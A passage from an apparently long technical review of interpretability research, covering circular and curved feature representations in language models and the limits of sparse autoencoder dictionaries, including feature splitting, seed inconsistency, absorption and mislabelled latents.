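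Engels and colleagues had called the circles "the fundamental unit of computation" for these tasks, which now looks too strong for Llama's addition. Feucht and colleagues replaced that account with another that still supports the general idea of two-dimensional features. The neurons that do the addition write to several other circles, with periods such as 5 and 10. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 share a position, so the angle gives the last digit.

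### Two meanings of "linear"

Chris Olah, a co-author of "Toy Models of Superposition", replied to the early version in July 2024 in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. The definition of a linear representation in "Toy Models of Superposition", Olah wrote, had run together two claims: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Elhage and colleagues had referred readers to an appendix on multidimensional features but never published it. Olah now proposed to call a representation linear if it meets two conditions, whatever the dimension of its features:

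- *Composition as addition*: the model represents several features together by adding their vectors.
- *Intensity as scaling*: the model represents a feature more strongly or weakly by making its vector longer or shorter.

A weekday circle can satisfy both conditions. Doubling Tuesday's vector from (0.62, 0.78) to (1.25, 1.56) makes Tuesday stronger without turning it into another day, because only the vector's angle determines the day. The conditions rule out a scheme in which the vector for "ten" is twice the vector for "five", because a strong five would then be the same as a weak ten.

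A feature can also be one-dimensional without being linear in this sense, as *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) points out. Suppose a direction carries only the cosine of the weekday's angle. Multiplying Tuesday's value of 0.62 by about 1.6 gives Monday's value of 1, and doubling it gives about 1.25, which is not the cosine of any angle. The paper also reports that ordered circles, such as the one for months, can emerge when a network compresses one-dimensional features. A circle in a plot therefore doesn't refute the one-dimensional view by itself.

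Olah considers mathematical linearity much more important than whether features are one-dimensional. If some features have several dimensions, most existing methods need little change, because a researcher interested only in Tuesday can treat its ray as an ordinary direction. If feature vectors don't add and scale linearly, researchers have to rethink basics such as how to interpret a model's weights. Engels and colleagues accepted the distinction, and they explain in the published paper that their features are non-linear only in that they need more than one dimension.

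We can always describe a curved feature as a collection of rays, so we have to choose between descriptions. Olah suggests deciding by continuity. If a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence for a single multidimensional feature. Another consideration is whether some set of one-dimensional features is an especially natural way to describe the curve. Olah was not confident that any of these definitions would last.

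### Between Tuesday and Wednesday

Engels and colleagues had run a version of this test by giving Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The activations shifted slightly towards Sunday and Tuesday respectively.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) provided evidence in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* that the path between days matters too. They fitted a smooth loop through the average activations for the seven days in Llama 3.1 8B. As they moved the model's activations along the loop, the most likely answer changed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. When they moved the activations in a straight line instead, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. The model's output probabilities also formed a loop, since most of the probability not given to the right day went to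 its neighbours. Distances along the two loops correlated at 0.99.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested both results, mainly on the same Llama model. Stating a clock time shifted the weekday's position by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", pushing the weekday halfway towards the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push along a separate early–late direction, outside the plane of the circle, made the predicted hour 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model represents the time of day, but apparently not as a position between two weekdays.

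The smooth transitions also depended on the layer. Wurgaft and colleagues had intervened at layer 28, close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues intervened at layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day and changed rapidly between days. In ordinary web text, the context shifted the activations for all seven days together, and once they subtracted this shared shift, the activations formed seven clusters. Prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" didn't fill the gaps between the clusters. The more uncertain the prompt, the closer the activation moved to the centre along one day's ray. This fits intensity as scaling if uncertainty makes a day's presence weaker.

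By Olah's test, the weekdays look more like seven rays than one continuous feature. Seven latents would describe them better than Engels and colleagues' argument suggests, although a list of latents would leave out the calendar order visible in the model's errors. The result may not extend to other circles. Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays are a discrete concept, and they left continuous concepts such as colour for later work.

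### Curves with values in between

Character count is a better candidate for a continuous feature. To predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, a model has to estimate how much of the line is left. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model's average activations for each count from 1 to 150 characters form a twisting curve, with 95 per cent of the variance in six dimensions. Ten latents cover the curve. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so both are active at 50 and neither is specific to that count.

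A linear probe read the count off a single direction very accurately, with an $R^2$ of 0.985, even though the model stores the count along a curve. A single direction would be a poor way to detect the end of a line. Attention heads compare vectors by their dot product, and if the count and the line width were lengths along one direction, the dot product would be their product. For a width of 50, counts of 30, 50 and 70 would give 1,500, 2,500 and 3,500, with no peak where the two match. With a curve, a head can rotate the counts so that each lines up with a slightly larger width, and the dot product is then highest when the line is nearly full. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this. They also replaced the six-dimensional part of the activity with the average for a different count, which changed whether Haiku broke the line.

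They use "feature manifold" for a curve or surface of this kind together with all its scaled copies, in line with Olah's conditions. They see the ten latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same object. The latents made the discovery possible, since the group had made little progress with probes alone. But describing the computation only through latents splits it into many small interactions, which they call a "complexity tax".

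In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) define a feature as a metric space, which is the set of values a concept can take, with a distance between any two. A concept that is only ever present or absent has one value. The dates of the year form a loop on which 31 December is one day from 1 January. Because this definition is based on the concept rather than the activations, whether a model represents the feature is a separate hypothesis. They propose that each value has its own direction, that nearby values have similar directions, and that distances along the resulting curve are proportional to distances in the concept.

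In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century lay in almost perfect order along a curve, but the distances between them didn't match the calendar, because recent years were further apart. When Modell and colleagues instead measured distance by the logarithm of 2019 minus the year, 2019 being the year of GPT-2's release, the fit improved to a correlation of 0.99. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. They chose this scale after the ordinary calendar had failed, so the close fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. They also plotted Mistral's weekdays in three dimensions and found that the circle bends through the third, so two dimensions are a simplification even for weekdays.

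Modell and colleagues suspect that curves also explain much *feature splitting*, in which a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones. The sparsity penalty would encourage latents to cover a curve piece by piece. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined how five types of sparse autoencoder handle such curves in Llama 3.1 8B. The autoencoders spread each curve over many partly redundant latents, whereas ideally a small fixed group would span the whole curve and be active at every point on it. For calendar years, some latents fired on years with a particular last digit, while others carried information about the decade.

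Grouping related latents is harder than it appears from Engels and colleagues' method. When Bhalla and colleagues took three latents each for colours, days and temperatures, the similarity of the latents' directions did not separate the three groups. Statistics on which latents tend to fire together or separately worked much better. They also revealed a curve nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain a measurement is in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still regard such grouping as a workaround, and want new tools designed to find curves and surfaces from the start.

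## Same activations, different dictionaries

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activation vectors can produce different lists of features. A larger dictionary divides the activity differently from a smaller one, and two dictionaries of the same size differ when their training starts from different random numbers. Researchers often write about "the features of a model" as if each model had one definite list of them, but if it did, the two autoencoders should produce roughly the same list.

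Bricken and colleagues reported the effect of dictionary size in 2023 and called it *feature splitting*. In one of their dictionaries, a single latent fired on base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, three latents replaced it: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Splitting alone doesn't refute the idea of a definite list of features, because the small dictionary might merge features that the larger one separates, and the splitting might stop once the dictionary is large enough to have a latent for every feature.

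### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its members can be broken into smaller parts). Most of their tests used eight autoencoders for the same layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents each.

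Their first method, *stitching*, takes a latent from a larger dictionary and adds its contribution to the output of a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and they call it a *novel latent*. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information and the output now includes it twice. They call such a latent a *reconstruction latent*, and it can replace its counterparts in the smaller dictionary.

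Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted the latents by direction. A latent counted as novel if its cosine similarity to every direction in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its similarity to the nearest directions in the smallest dictionary is only about 0.3. On text where this latent is active, the smallest dictionary's reconstruction error was 0.589 higher than elsewhere, while the larger dictionary's was only 0.293 higher. The smallest dictionary had therefore missed information that the larger one captured, rather than only representing the same information more coarsely.

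Some reconstruction latents were narrower versions of one latent in the smaller dictionary, as feature splitting would predict. More surprisingly, others resembled several of the smaller dictionary's latents at once, as if the larger dictionary had merged them.

### Six latents or nine

Smith's imaginary model of coloured shapes, with three colours and three shapes, shows why a larger dictionary might merge concepts. The model has a direction for each colour and each shape, and all six directions have length one and are at right angles to each other. It represents a blue square as the sum of the "blue" and "square" directions.

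A dictionary of six latents uses two of them for each input, both with an activation of 1, so the L1 penalty is 2. In a dictionary of nine, with one latent for each combination, a single latent is enough. The sum of the two directions has length √2, so a "blue square" latent pointing along it needs an activation of only 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, and the penalty favours the nine. If the shapes also come in three sizes, the difference grows:

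| Inputs vary in | One latent per value | L1 penalty | One latent per combination | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | 6 latents, 2 active | 2 | 9 latents, 1 active | 1.41 |
| Colour, shape and size | 9 latents, 3 active | 3 | 27 latents, 1 active | 1.73 |

All nine labels in the larger dictionary would be correct, and each latent would fire on exactly the inputs its label describes. Yet the model was constructed to represent colours and shapes separately, and it has no unit for blue squares. This difference matters for new inputs. Suppose the autoencoder's training data contained no red triangles, so the larger dictionary covers only eight combinations. The "red circle" latent needs a bias that stops it from firing on things that are only red, and the "blue triangle" latent needs one that stops it from firing on things that are only triangular. A red triangle would therefore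 activate none of the eight latents, while the dictionary of six would still describe it as red and triangular.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in a real dictionary by training a second autoencoder, a *meta-SAE*, on the directions of the dictionary's latents. The dictionary had 49,152 latents, and the meta-SAE represented each of their directions with about four of its own 2,304 units. The direction of a latent for Albert Einstein broke down into units for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The direction of a latent for the Android operating system broke down into units for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

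A sparse autoencoder will break almost any set of vectors into parts, so finding parts proves little by itself. But these parts did carry information about the latents they came from. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of a small dictionary trained directly on GPT-2's activations. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the latents' directions, so the "Einstein" latent may well contain something that the parts found don't capture.

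*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives such effects from the training objective alone. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for dogs and another for labradors. The labrador latent fires only when the dog latent does, and Dorrell proves that no optimal dictionary contains such a pair unless their directions are identical. Training can avoid such a pair by splitting "dog" into breeds that never occur together, or by silencing the "dog" latent on labradors, a fault known as absorption. Splitting is therefore not evidence against a broad "dog" representation in the model, because the autoencoder would split it anyway.

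The same analysis implies that, with no limit on dictionary size, splitting can continue until each data point has its own latent. Whenever two latents with different directions reconstruct an activation vector together, a single latent pointing straight at that vector would have a lower penalty, just as 1.41 is less than 2. A dictionary with one latent for each data point is therefore optimal, although data points along the same ray can share a latent. The nine coloured shapes are a small example of this limit, since there are only nine different inputs. Dorrell's proofs concern an idealised autoencoder with an L1 penalty, and no real dictionary is anywhere near that large, but the proofs give no reason to expect splitting to end at the model's own units.

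### The same size, a different seed

The random seed determines an autoencoder's initial weights. It has nothing to do with the language model, so if autoencoders recovered a definite set of units, changing the seed should make little difference. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both.

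Latents come in no particular order, so number 12 in one dictionary might correspond to number 30,000 in the other. Paulo and Belrose paired them using the Hungarian algorithm, which gives each latent exactly one partner and maximizes the average cosine similarity. They did this once for the decoder directions and once for the encoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared. For two larger dictionaries trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents each, the figure was 30 per cent. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

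Shared latents were easier to explain on average, but some unshared latents also had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to fragments of longer words. A single training run therefore misses interpretable latents that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activity rather than a universal list of what the model "truly" uses.

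Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reply in *Position* that such pessimism is premature and that the field should make consistency between runs a goal. If dictionaries change from run to run, researchers must reinterpret the latents each time, and others cannot easily check their findings. Song and colleagues measure consistency by pairing latents one-to-one across runs and averaging the cosine similarity of the pairs. With TopK autoencoders and settings chosen for consistency, they reached 0.80 on Pythia 160M.

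That result only partly conflicts with the 42 per cent, because an average can be high even when a minority of latents have no real counterpart. In their data, about one pair in six had a similarity below 0.58. Their dictionaries were also half the size, and Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller dictionaries agree more. Similarity also varied with how often latents fired, averaging 0.96 for the most frequently active group and 0.51 for the rarest. Consistency is therefore lowest for rare concepts, which are often the reason for building a large dictionary.

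Researchers disagree about which design is most consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than the standard design with an L1 penalty, but Paulo and Belrose found the reverse. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues also found the L1 design more consistent in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), where they counted how often each latent reappeared across many runs on GPT-2. With the L1 penalty, 81 per cent of latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, compared with 52 per cent for TopK at similar sparsity. But the L1 dictionary explained less of the variance (83 per cent against 89), so a researcher who wants the more stable dictionary may have to accept a less accurate one.

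In the TopK setting, longer training reduced the share of latents that almost never reappeared, but this share levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues found that these unstable latents matter less to the model's predictions and more often respond to surface details such as fragments of words. Together, though, they occupy nearly the same region of activation space in every run, so they aren't just noise. Their directions within that region differ between runs, much as the axes of a plane can be drawn at any angle. An artificial test used 100 known directions, with 80 spread out freely and 20 in one shared plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, while latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

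The number of latents allowed to fire can matter more than the seed. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK autoencoders with three seeds on a smaller Pythia model. When they let 64 latents fire per token, 64 per cent of the dictionary recurred across all three seeds. The share was 56 per cent with 128 latents and 3 per cent with 256, partly because most latents then hardly ever fired. Lim and colleagues could also predict fairly well from a single run which latents would recur. Latents with close neighbours in the dictionary recurred more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what they had expected.

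Even similar dictionaries may describe the same text differently. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) compared TopK autoencoders on Pythia 160M, each with 40 latents active per token, whose paired directions had an average similarity of 0.81. Of all the latents active in either autoencoder on a token, only 40 per cent were active in both, or about 23 of each autoencoder's 40. Allowing negative activations raised the overlap to 63 per cent.

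Agreement between seeds also can't establish whether a dictionary contains the model's own units. If we trained nine-latent autoencoders on the coloured shapes, every seed might learn the same nine combinations, giving a perfect consistency score even though the model represents six things. The example doesn't contradict the more modest claim by Song and colleagues, who regard consistency as a prerequisite for finding canonical units, to be met before addressing completeness and atomicity.

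### When the right directions can be recovered

If data consist of a few directions added together, a theorem can sometimes guarantee that only one dictionary fits. Song and colleagues rely on a theorem about dictionaries that reconstruct the data exactly with at most $k$ active latents. Given enough varied data, any two such dictionaries differ only in the order and scale of their latents, provided that neither can describe the same vector in two ways. The directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) break this condition when two latents may be active, because (3, 4) is both 3(1, 0) + 4(0, 1) and 5(0.6, 0.8).

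Real autoencoders don't reconstruct exactly, and nobody knows how many latents they should have. Song and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong number on artificial data with 80 true directions. Autoencoders with 160 latents matched the true directions well, with an average similarity of 0.95, but agreed with one another at only 0.77, because several latents could represent the same true direction equally well. With 800 true directions and only 80 latents, similarity to the true directions was 0.75 and agreement between autoencoders was 0.60. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) extends the theory to cases where the number of features is unknown, but it identifies the *minimal* set of features that accounts for the data, which is not the set selected by an objective that favors nine latents over six.

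*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that sparse autoencoders fully recover the features under extreme sparsity, where features are so rare that two almost never occur together, as long as the dictionary is large enough and the directions don't interfere positively. The coloured shapes don't meet the sparsity condition, since each has both a colour and a shape. Most text probably doesn't either, because a single token can be a noun, be in French and belong to a legal document.

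Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, takes another route and recovers directions from the way a function responds to them. The function has the form

$$f(x) = \sum_i \sigma_i(v_i \cdot x),$$

where each $v_i$ is a feature direction and $\sigma_i$ is any reasonably smooth response to it. Liu's algorithm may choose inputs and observe the outputs. It finds every direction with a nonlinear response, even if there are more directions than dimensions, provided that no two are nearly identical. The number of queries it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

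The condition that the responses be nonlinear is necessary. A function that adds linear responses to the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) outputs $x_1 + x_2$, which is also the output of a single linear response to (1, 1). If each response instead sets negative values to zero, the function's graph has creases along $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 0$, and both directions can be identified from them.

This suggests a way to decide between six and nine. If the rest of the model responds separately to "blue" and to "square", Liu's method would in principle find the six colours and shapes. If it responds to blue squares as a unit, the method would find the nine combinations. An autoencoder can't distinguish these cases because it uses only the activations, which are the same in both. However, Liu's theorem assumes that the whole function is a sum of responses to single directions. The remaining layers of a transformer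 may not have that form, because they repeatedly combine earlier results.

All such guarantees depend on assumptions about the data, and every autoencoder has some built into its design. A ReLU latent fires on everything beyond a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates the concept from everything else. A TopK latent fires only if its score is among the highest, so its firing depends on the other latents in the dictionary. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, credit Hindupur and colleagues (2025) with showing that different designs encode different assumptions about the data. They add that the design also affects the angles between latents. If the encoder and decoder must share the same vectors and there is no bias, training pushes latents that fire together towards right angles. With a bias or a separate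 encoder, such latents can overlap. Right angles between latents may therefore reflect the autoencoder's design rather than a separation in the model.

The choice of training text matters too. Dorrell checked about 3,700 latents of a GPT-2 dictionary on English web pages and found that no pair violated a condition that every optimal dictionary must meet. The same dictionary violated it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. A dictionary that is optimal for one collection of English web pages can therefore be suboptimal for the same model reading French.

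### Counting features

Templeton and colleagues thought that their largest dictionary, with 34 million latents, was far from a complete set of the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. One piece of evidence was that Claude could name every London borough, but they found latents for only about 60 per cent of them. This is good evidence because the list of boroughs was fixed in advance, independently of the autoencoder. The novel latents that Leask and colleagues found in larger dictionaries support the same conclusion for GPT-2.

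Calling 34 million a small *fraction* of Claude's features, however, requires a total. The model of coloured shapes has six or nine features depending on the size of the dictionary, and if the shapes also come in three sizes, it has nine or 27. In Dorrell's limit, the total depends on how much text the researchers collected. Pooling different runs doesn't produce a stable total either. If 35 per cent of the latents in each of Paulo and Belrose's nine dictionaries appear in none of the others, the nine together contain about 100,000 latents that only one run found, about three times the size of one dictionary. Each further seed would probably add more, even though the language model stays the same.

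Sometimes the model itself represents one concept in more than one way. Lee, Kwon and colleagues studied models that place images and text in a common space (*Same Concept, Different Directions*, 2026). They trained one autoencoder on the image vectors and another on the text vectors, and looked for pairs of latents that respond to the same concept. The two latents for baseball tended to fire on matching pictures and captions, but their directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.58. An autoencoder trained on both kinds of vector reconstructs them best by giving baseball two latents. Baseball is one feature if we count input properties, but two if we count directions.

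Researchers also can't get the total by counting the properties used to create the data. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, a dictionary can differ from the list of those properties and still describe the model correctly. For example, a model might treat "blue square" as a single property even if the people who made the images chose colour and shape separately.

A count is still informative if it is reported with the conditions it was measured under. For example, we can check whether one autoencoder's dictionary has 12 million latents that fire at least once in ten million tokens. We can also check claims about its coverage, such as that it has latents for 60 per cent of London boroughs.

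### Dictionaries that sort inputs into cases

A dictionary can be useful even if it doesn't contain the variables that the model computes with. Software testers routinely divide a program's inputs into classes that the program should treat alike, then test a few examples from each class. The nine latents for coloured shapes can supply these classes. If a researcher can confirm that the model treats all blue squares alike, they can test a few pictures of blue squares instead of thousands, whether or not the model has a unit for "blue square".

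The right level of detail also depends on what the model has learned. For a rule such as addition, a separate latent for every sum would hide the computation. For facts that follow no rule, such as the capitals of countries, there may be nothing more general to find, and a latent for each fact would describe the model's knowledge well. Leask and colleagues therefore advise researchers to try dictionaries of several sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

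Sorting inputs into cases works less well for predicting how a model will respond to inputs unlike any in the data. A safety researcher who has tested all eight known combinations still has no latent for the red triangle. To predict how the model will respond to it, the researcher needs to know whether the model computes with colours and shapes.

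## Latents that do not match their labels: "starts with S" and "coffee"

Even a researcher who only wants to sort inputs into cases has to know which inputs each latent fires on, but later readers see only a short label for most latents.

### How a latent gets its name

The simplest way to label a latent is to read the texts on which it fires most strongly and write down what they have in common. Large dictionaries have too many latents for people to do this, so researchers give the texts to a language model and ask for a short description. The strongest examples are often very similar, so the description tends to follow their exact wording. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) therefore uses five of the strongest examples and five random ones, and also lists the words the latent makes more or less likely to come next.

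*DECODE* (2026) points out that no official answer exists to check a label against, so researchers test whether the label predicts the latent's behaviour. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines a version of this test in which a second language model uses only the label to guess whether the latent fires on new texts. The labels for one public autoencoder scored 0.84 out of 1 on average.

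A label can score well without identifying the latent. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) found that experts labelling 722 latents by hand had given the label "plural nouns" to 101 of them, spread over 18 layers of two models. McCann also notes that autoencoders trained on networks with random weights get similar scores. Other labels are wrong. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), an existing method had labelled a latent "third-person singular verbs", but texts written to fit that label did not activate it. The latent fires on the word "Hates" in film titles.

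### Specificity and sensitivity

In July 2024, Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson at Anthropic separated two things that a label seems to promise:

- *Specificity* is the probability that the concept is present, given that the latent fires.
- *Sensitivity* is the probability that the latent fires, given that the concept is present.

For example, the 81 per cent figure for the Arabic-script latent A/1/3450 is a specificity. Machine-learning researchers usually call these two quantities precision and recall.

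"Scaling Monosemanticity" had measured specificity but only roughly checked sensitivity, so the Anthropic researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how relevant 160,000 short passages were to each of four concepts from that paper. The Golden Gate Bridge came up too rarely to test. For the other three (brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions), the latents highlighted in the paper mostly did not fire, even on passages rated 9 or 10 out of 10. The brain-science latent was inactive throughout a passage about how nerve fibres fail to grow through scar tissue, as was the tourism latent on a description of Angkor Wat.

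Other latents did better than the highlighted ones. One fired in every highly rated passage about tourist attractions, although it responds more narrowly to their history. Another fired close to the word "brain", often where the highlighted latent was inactive. The researchers concluded that several latents may together represent a broad topic, and that people should be careful about calling any one of them *the* feature for it.

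Part of the shortfall may come from labels that are too broad. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided this problem by testing latents without their labels. They showed a language model 15 texts that activate a latent, asked for ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated it. Most latents did well, but of 1,347 whose labels had scored at least 0.9, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The quality of the new texts does not explain these results, because people who did not know where each text came from judged 79 per cent of those that failed to activate the latent indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 per cent for texts that had activated it.

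Larger dictionaries were less sensitive. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. These averages exclude latents that fire rarely, so they give little information about rare concepts.

### Why the latent for "starts with S" misses "short"

One cause of low sensitivity is built into the training objective. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested latents on an easily checked property, the first letter of a word. They use "latent" for the autoencoder's units and "feature" for the concepts. They mainly used Gemma Scope, DeepMind's public collection of autoencoders for Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B.

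In one of these autoencoders, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score, which accounts for both false positives and missed cases, is 0.81 out of 1. But it doesn't fire on "short", although Gemma can spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants, fires instead.

To find the missing information about the S, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from the activation vector along one direction. Latent 1085's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction. Removing it hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other latent. After the researchers took the S direction out of latent 1085, removing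 the rest of it had no significant effect. They named this fault *absorption* because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general latent's function.

Two latents are enough to show why the sparsity penalty rewards this. Let the first coordinate of an activation vector stand for "starts with S" and the second for the word "short". "Sun" is then (1, 0), and "short" is (1, 1), because it also starts with S. An autoencoder could use one latent for each coordinate, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Alternatively, it could do the following:

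- The S latent keeps the direction (1, 0), but its encoder row is (1, −1). Its activation is 1 for "sun" and 1 − 1 = 0 for "short".
- The "short" latent has the direction (0.71, 0.71) and the encoder row (0, 1.41). Its activation is 0 for "sun" and 1.41 for "short", and 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (1, 1).

| Word | Separate latents | L1 penalty | With absorption | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
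| "short" | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both versions reconstruct both words exactly, so training favours absorption. Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result for every degree of absorption $\delta$ from 0 to 1, without requiring directions of length one. If $p_{11}$ is the share of inputs with both properties and $p_{10}$ the share with only the general one, the average penalty is

$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10},$$

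which falls steadily as $\delta$ rises.

This works only because "short" always starts with S. If the second property could occur alone, as (0, 1), the absorbing latent would wrongly output (1, 1). In an artificial test with four properties, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another. When the researchers also varied the strength of the general property, its latent sometimes fired weakly on the shared cases, at 0.22 instead of 1, and sometimes not at all.

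### How common absorption is

To measure absorption in real autoencoders, Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma with a few words and their first letters, then asked for the first letter of another word. They identified the main latents for each letter, allowing for cases such as L, which one autoencoder had split into a capital and a lower-case latent. Then they took the words on which all the main latents were silent but the probe was right, and estimated the effect of removing each latent that was active. A word counted as absorbed if two things were true of the latent with the largest effect: its effect exceeded the next largest by at least 1.0, and its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's. The absorption rate is

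$$\frac{\text{number of absorbed words}}{\text{number of words the probe correctly assigns to the letter}}.$$

The researchers picked the thresholds by inspecting examples. They think the rate is an underestimate, because it misses words where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent still fires weakly. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for autoencoders, has a graded version that measures how much of the S direction comes from absorbing latents. In the artificial case where the general latent fires at 0.22, that share is about 0.78.

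Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma and some L1 and TopK autoencoders that they trained themselves on two other small models. Absorption was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. When few latents could be active at once, the letter latents tended to have high specificity but low sensitivity. Allowing more to be active tended to reverse this, so adjusting the sparsity didn't solve the problem. No autoencoder's letter latents were as accurate as the probes.

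A different training objective helps much more. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) trains nested dictionaries. The first 2,048 latents are trained to reconstruct the activation vector on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. Suppose the S latent is in the smallest dictionary and the "short" latent is not. On (1, 1), the smallest dictionary has a squared error of 2 if the S latent does not fire, and only 1 if it fires at 1. Training therefore pushes the S latent to fire on "short" as well.

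With 40 latents active on average, the nested autoencoder had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard design. Its drawbacks were modest. It explained 70 per cent of the variance instead of 72 and took about 50 per cent longer to train. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that faults like absorption are not fundamental to sparse autoencoders. This is convincing for absorption on the spelling task. But Tian and colleagues found that nested autoencoders, too, become less sensitive as they get larger, so absorption is probably not the only reason latents miss cases.

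### Coffee, coffins and cups of poison

Absorption leaves gaps in a latent whose label is otherwise good, but the label itself can also be wrong. Raphael Ronge, Markus Maier and Frederick Eberhardt found this when they tried to replicate "Scaling Monosemanticity" in January 2026. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, they used Llama 3.1 8B and a public set of 32 autoencoders, one for each layer, with 32,768 latents each. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the labels.

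The basic results held up. A latent in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and more strongly when a sentence was more closely about coffee. When the researchers amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Latents for sadness, for lists and for phrases like "would have" also behaved as labelled.

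Other latents did not match their labels. A latent in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" fires on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and asked the model to finish a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A latent for Morocco also fires on "morsel" and "morals". Another, supposedly about drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", fires after "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink is poison, but not on the word "coffee" alone.

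Ronge and colleagues take the letter-sequence cases as evidence against the claim that autoencoders extract human concepts. The coffin case seems to support a narrower conclusion, that the latent has the wrong label, because its activations and its effect on the output both fit a detector for "coff".

Latents with similar labels also behaved differently. Five latents in layer 18 have labels about coffee, including "coffee culture" and "cultural significance". The researchers chose ten terms to suit each label, but the latents did not respond most strongly to the terms chosen for them. Amplifying a tennis latent first changed the sport the model named as its favourite from baseball to soccer, and produced tennis only at twice that strength. Amplifying a latent for the health effects of coffee produced coffee at one setting and hot tea at a slightly higher one.

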